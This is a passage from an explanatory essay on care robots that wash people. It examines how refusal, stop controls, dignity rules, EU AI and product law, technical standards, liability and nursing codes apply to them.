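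Fixed limits work better here. The manufacturer could prevent a time limit from ending a wash halfway or making the robot take over from the person. The manager would still decide how many baths to schedule. At an average of 15 minutes, 16 baths fit into the morning, so four people would have to bathe in the afternoon or on another day. The manager would also see that the home is an hour short, which the 12-minute limit had hidden.

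These cases suggest that the care recipient should control what happens to her body, including how often the robot asks, while the provider divides up shared time and equipment. Fixed limits suit the few matters where hardly anyone would want an exception, such as scalding water or hidden remote operators.

Even a good rule, such as requiring a robot to stop whenever a person says "no", can be too rigid. After a stroke, some people repeat one word whatever they mean. A man might say "no, no" while holding out his arms for the towel, and a robot following this rule would never bathe him. The fixed rule should instead be that the robot stops when he refuses. People who know him can decide which signs count as refusal, and the home should record who decided and why.

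### Who can stop the machine

Anyone in the room, including a visitor or a roommate, should be able to stop a washing robot, because a needless stop usually delays the wash by only a few minutes. The robot should then leave the person safe and covered, as it would after a refusal, and call a care worker. *Robotics for Good Care* (2020), an opinion from the German Ethics Council, which independently advises Germany's government and parliament, calls for safeguards such as an emergency shutdown.

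The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has a narrower rule. Developers of "high-risk" systems must let the people overseeing them interrupt them, with a stop button or something similar. In a care home, those people would normally be staff, and the rule does not require a button that the person being bathed can reach.

### What the rules cover

The rules that mention dignity and refusal mostly bind care providers. The rules for products deal mainly with injury.

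| Rules | Whom they bind | Dignity | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nursing-home resident rights | Homes in Medicare or Medicaid | Yes | Yes |
| England's Regulations 10, 11 and 13 | Registered care providers | Yes | Yes, through consent and limits on restraint |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Mainly manufacturers | Only as part of fundamental rights in general | Staff can stop the system, but the care recipient has no such right |
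| EU machinery and medical-device rules | Mainly manufacturers | Not in everyday care | Not in everyday care |
| ISO 13482 | Manufacturers that adopt it | No heading in the 2024 draft's general requirements | No heading there either |
| IEC 63310 | Manufacturers that adopt it | Privacy only | No heading |

### American and English rules for providers

The American rules are in section 483.10 of the federal regulations for nursing homes that take part in Medicare or Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. The eCFR's *Requirements for States and Long Term Care Facilities* gives the text as of July 2026. Residents can choose their schedules, refuse or stop treatment, and help set the type, amount, frequency and duration of their care. The home must tell them in advance what care they will receive and what type of caregiver will provide it. It may not restrain them for discipline or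 its own convenience.

A 12-minute limit for every resident would be hard to reconcile with a resident's right to help decide the duration of her care. The rules would also protect Mrs Hall if she moved into such a home, because the home is not allowed to give her daughter more authority than Mrs Hall or a court has granted. Even a court-appointed representative has to consider the resident's wishes.

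Some of the wording leaves gaps. The phrase "type of care giver" was presumably written with people in mind, so a home might claim that it needn't mention a robot. It might also claim that a shower isn't "treatment", but residents have a separate right to make choices about parts of their lives that matter to them.

During a stay that Medicare or Medicaid covers, a nursing home can't charge extra for bathing assistance or incontinence care, but it can charge for optional services such as privately hired aides. The text of the rules doesn't settle whether a home with a bathing robot could count the robot as the required assistance and charge for a human helper as an optional service.

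In England, the Care Quality Commission (CQC) registers and inspects care providers. Regulation 10 of the *Health and Social Care Act 2008 (Regulated Activities) Regulations 2014* requires providers to treat people with dignity and respect. Under CQC's guidance, staff must protect the privacy of people in their care even when those people are asleep or unconscious or lack capacity, so it covers the man who lies exposed by an open door and doesn't notice. Providers must also make every reasonable effort to respect people's preferences about who gives them intimate care, such as a request for staff of a particular sex. A preference for a person over a machine, or the reverse, seems similar enough to be covered too.

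Regulation 13 deals with restraint and degrading treatment. It defines restraint as using or threatening force to make someone do something they resist, or restricting their movement, including by mechanical means, whether or not they resist. A belt on a bath lift can therefore be a restraint even if the person using it sits quietly. Restraint is allowed only if it is necessary to prevent harm and proportionate to the risk. A dirty arm would rarely justify it, but faeces on broken skin might.

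CQC also lists examples of degrading treatment, including leaving people naked or partly covered, or on the toilet for a long time with no way to call for help. A robot that responded to a refusal by switching itself off could leave someone in one of these situations and put the home in breach. In the same guidance, CQC tells providers to allow enough time for each person's needs and preferences, which counts against the 12-minute limit.

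CQC can prosecute providers for breaching the main parts of Regulation 13 if the breach causes avoidable harm or a significant risk of it. It cannot prosecute them for breaching Regulation 10, but it can take other action. According to CQC's *Regulations for service providers and managers*, providers may depart from the guidance but must then show that they still meet the regulations.

Regulation 11 requires consent to care unless the person lacks capacity, according to CQC's *Regulations most relevant to assessment of providers*. For people without capacity, the Mental Capacity Act requires care to be in their best interests. The Act protects a care worker who restrains someone only if the worker reasonably believes restraint is necessary to prevent harm to that person, and if the restraint is proportionate to the likelihood and seriousness of the harm. A home that programmed a robot to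 hold everyone who struggled would not have assessed whether restraint was necessary or proportionate for each person.

### European rules for products

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the EU's AI Act in July 2026 so that the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. How these duties will affect a care robot depends on how the law classifies it.

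A robot sold to help staff wash people may count only as machinery. Under the amendment, most of the AI Act does not apply directly to machinery, but the European Commission must add similar requirements to the machinery rules by the same date. These include human oversight, but not the Act's separate duty for organisations using high-risk AI to assign competent people to oversee it. A bathing robot might therefore need a stop button without any AI rule requiring the care home to keep someone near it.

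A robot may instead be a medical device if its manufacturer says it compensates for a disability. Team-NB, an association of the organisations that assess medical devices, points out that the AI Act still applies directly to them, but the Act's high-risk duties cover only devices that need an outside assessment. Ordinary patient hoists are in the lowest risk class, where manufacturers generally assess their own products, and a bathing robot could be in that class too.

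The EU may change how it regulates AI in medical devices. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The Council of the EU (2026) reports that the European Parliament hopes to vote on its position in early 2027.

Some robots will be exempt from the new duties even after 2028. A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This gives the manufacturer a reason not to improve a poor refusal detector.

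The amendment also changed the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether a product's AI is high-risk. AI counts as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger health and safety. Functions meant only for convenience or user assistance are not safety functions.

Software that limits an arm's force clearly qualifies, but a refusal detector is harder to classify. Its manufacturer could describe it as a comfort feature, and if it fails, the robot may wash someone against her will without injuring her. As in the McDonald case, how the detector is described could determine what protection she gets.

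### Technical standards

Standards are usually voluntary, though manufacturers often use them to show that they comply with the law. ISO 13482 is the main international safety standard for robots that work close to people. The 2014 edition covers "personal care robots", but the revision has the broader title "service robots", as DIN's *Robotics* shows. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the revision as a final draft in the approval phase.

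The contents list of ISO's 2024 draft mostly names physical hazards, such as batteries, extreme temperatures, collisions and loss of balance. It also includes mental stress and autonomous decisions. A manufacturer could treat ignoring a person's refusal as a hazard under either of the last two headings, but the general safety requirements have no heading for consent.

The draft revision contains no requirements for transporting people, according to the German summary of ISO's *Robotics* (2024). If carrying someone from a bed to a wheelchair counts as transport, it would not cover one of a care robot's most dangerous tasks.

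IEC 63310, *Functional performance criteria for AAL robots used in connected home environment* (2025), covers robots for "active assisted living" at home. It deals with usability, accessibility, data privacy, emergency alarms and training, but excludes safety and medical uses. A robot could probably meet it and still bathe someone who was refusing. IEC does not certify products itself, so a claim that a robot meets the standard comes from the manufacturer or an independent certifier.

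### Who answers for harm

Suppose a care home makes its robot's refusal detector less sensitive because it keeps raising false alarms. The robot then bathes a woman who is crying out, and bruises her wrist. For weeks afterwards she screams whenever anyone brings a towel. The home blames the manufacturer for the false alarms, and the manufacturer blames the home for changing the setting. The care worker was in the next room because the rota gave her two people to look after at once.

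The German Ethics Council says it should always be clear which people or institutions are responsible for the proper use of a robot, and that victims should be reliably compensated. Its suggestions include liability that applies regardless of fault and can't be disclaimed, rules on who has to prove what, and insurance. These measures would help the woman a great deal, because she may be unable to describe what happened and her family can't inspect the software.

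The EU's new product liability directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defects, including software defects, without proof of negligence. The woman's bruise would count as damage, and so would a medically recognised psychological injury. Humiliation alone would not, so a manufacturer might owe her nothing if its robot left her naked in front of visitors.

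The home could be responsible even if nobody meant to hurt her. Under the American nursing-home rules, abuse requires a deliberate act but not an intent to harm. Neglect covers a home's failure, deliberate or not, to provide what a resident needs to avoid pain or emotional distress.

It would be fair to hold the manufacturer responsible for the detector it sold, and the home responsible for the settings and the staff rota. The care worker should answer only for what she could have noticed and prevented. This requires a record of every change to the settings and who made it. Without that record, the blame may fall on whoever was nearest. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because she takes the blame for a system she barely controlled.

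### What nurses may leave to a machine

The International Council of Nurses mentions care robots in its 2021 code and asks nurses to make sure that such technology supports human relationships and does not replace them. The American Nurses Association's 2015 code (revised in 2025) treats technology as an addition to a nurse's knowledge and skill. It also holds nurses accountable for their practice even when technology fails, which could be unfair to a nurse who had no say in buying or setting up the robot.

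The German Ethics Council likewise wants robots to complement human care. It recommends that care guidelines state which parts of care can be handed wholly or partly to technology and which should stay free of robots, but it does not draw up that list. The Council does not reserve washing for humans, because it accepts that some people would find it a relief to have no carer close to them during intimate washing.

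The Austrian Bioethics Commission's *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018) stresses the differences between older people. According to the German Ethics Council's summary, it calls for data protection and for robots that are easy to adjust as needs change. Easy adjustment helps a woman whose grip is weakening, but it would also make it easier for Mrs Hall's daughter to change the settings.

The German Ethics Council comes close to saying that people must be able to have a human carer instead of a robot. It says staff should explain how the robot would benefit the particular person, what alternatives there are, and what would happen if she refused, and that the care recipient has the final say. It also says that homes should not justify robots on financial or organisational grounds alone, and that insurers should not make it harder to get human help where good care requires it. But it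 mentions alternatives only "if applicable", and does not say outright that anyone who refuses a robot must be offered a human for the same task.

That guarantee matters because many people may refuse. The Council cites a German survey in which three-quarters of respondents approved of a robot that reminds people to take medicine, eat or drink, but only half approved of one that helps people use the toilet. Suppose a home with 20 residents buys a washing robot and keeps only enough staff to wash four of them by hand. If half the residents would rather have a person, six of those ten must accept the robot or go unwashed. If they give in, the home will record 16 residents as having agreed to the robot, including the six who wanted a person.
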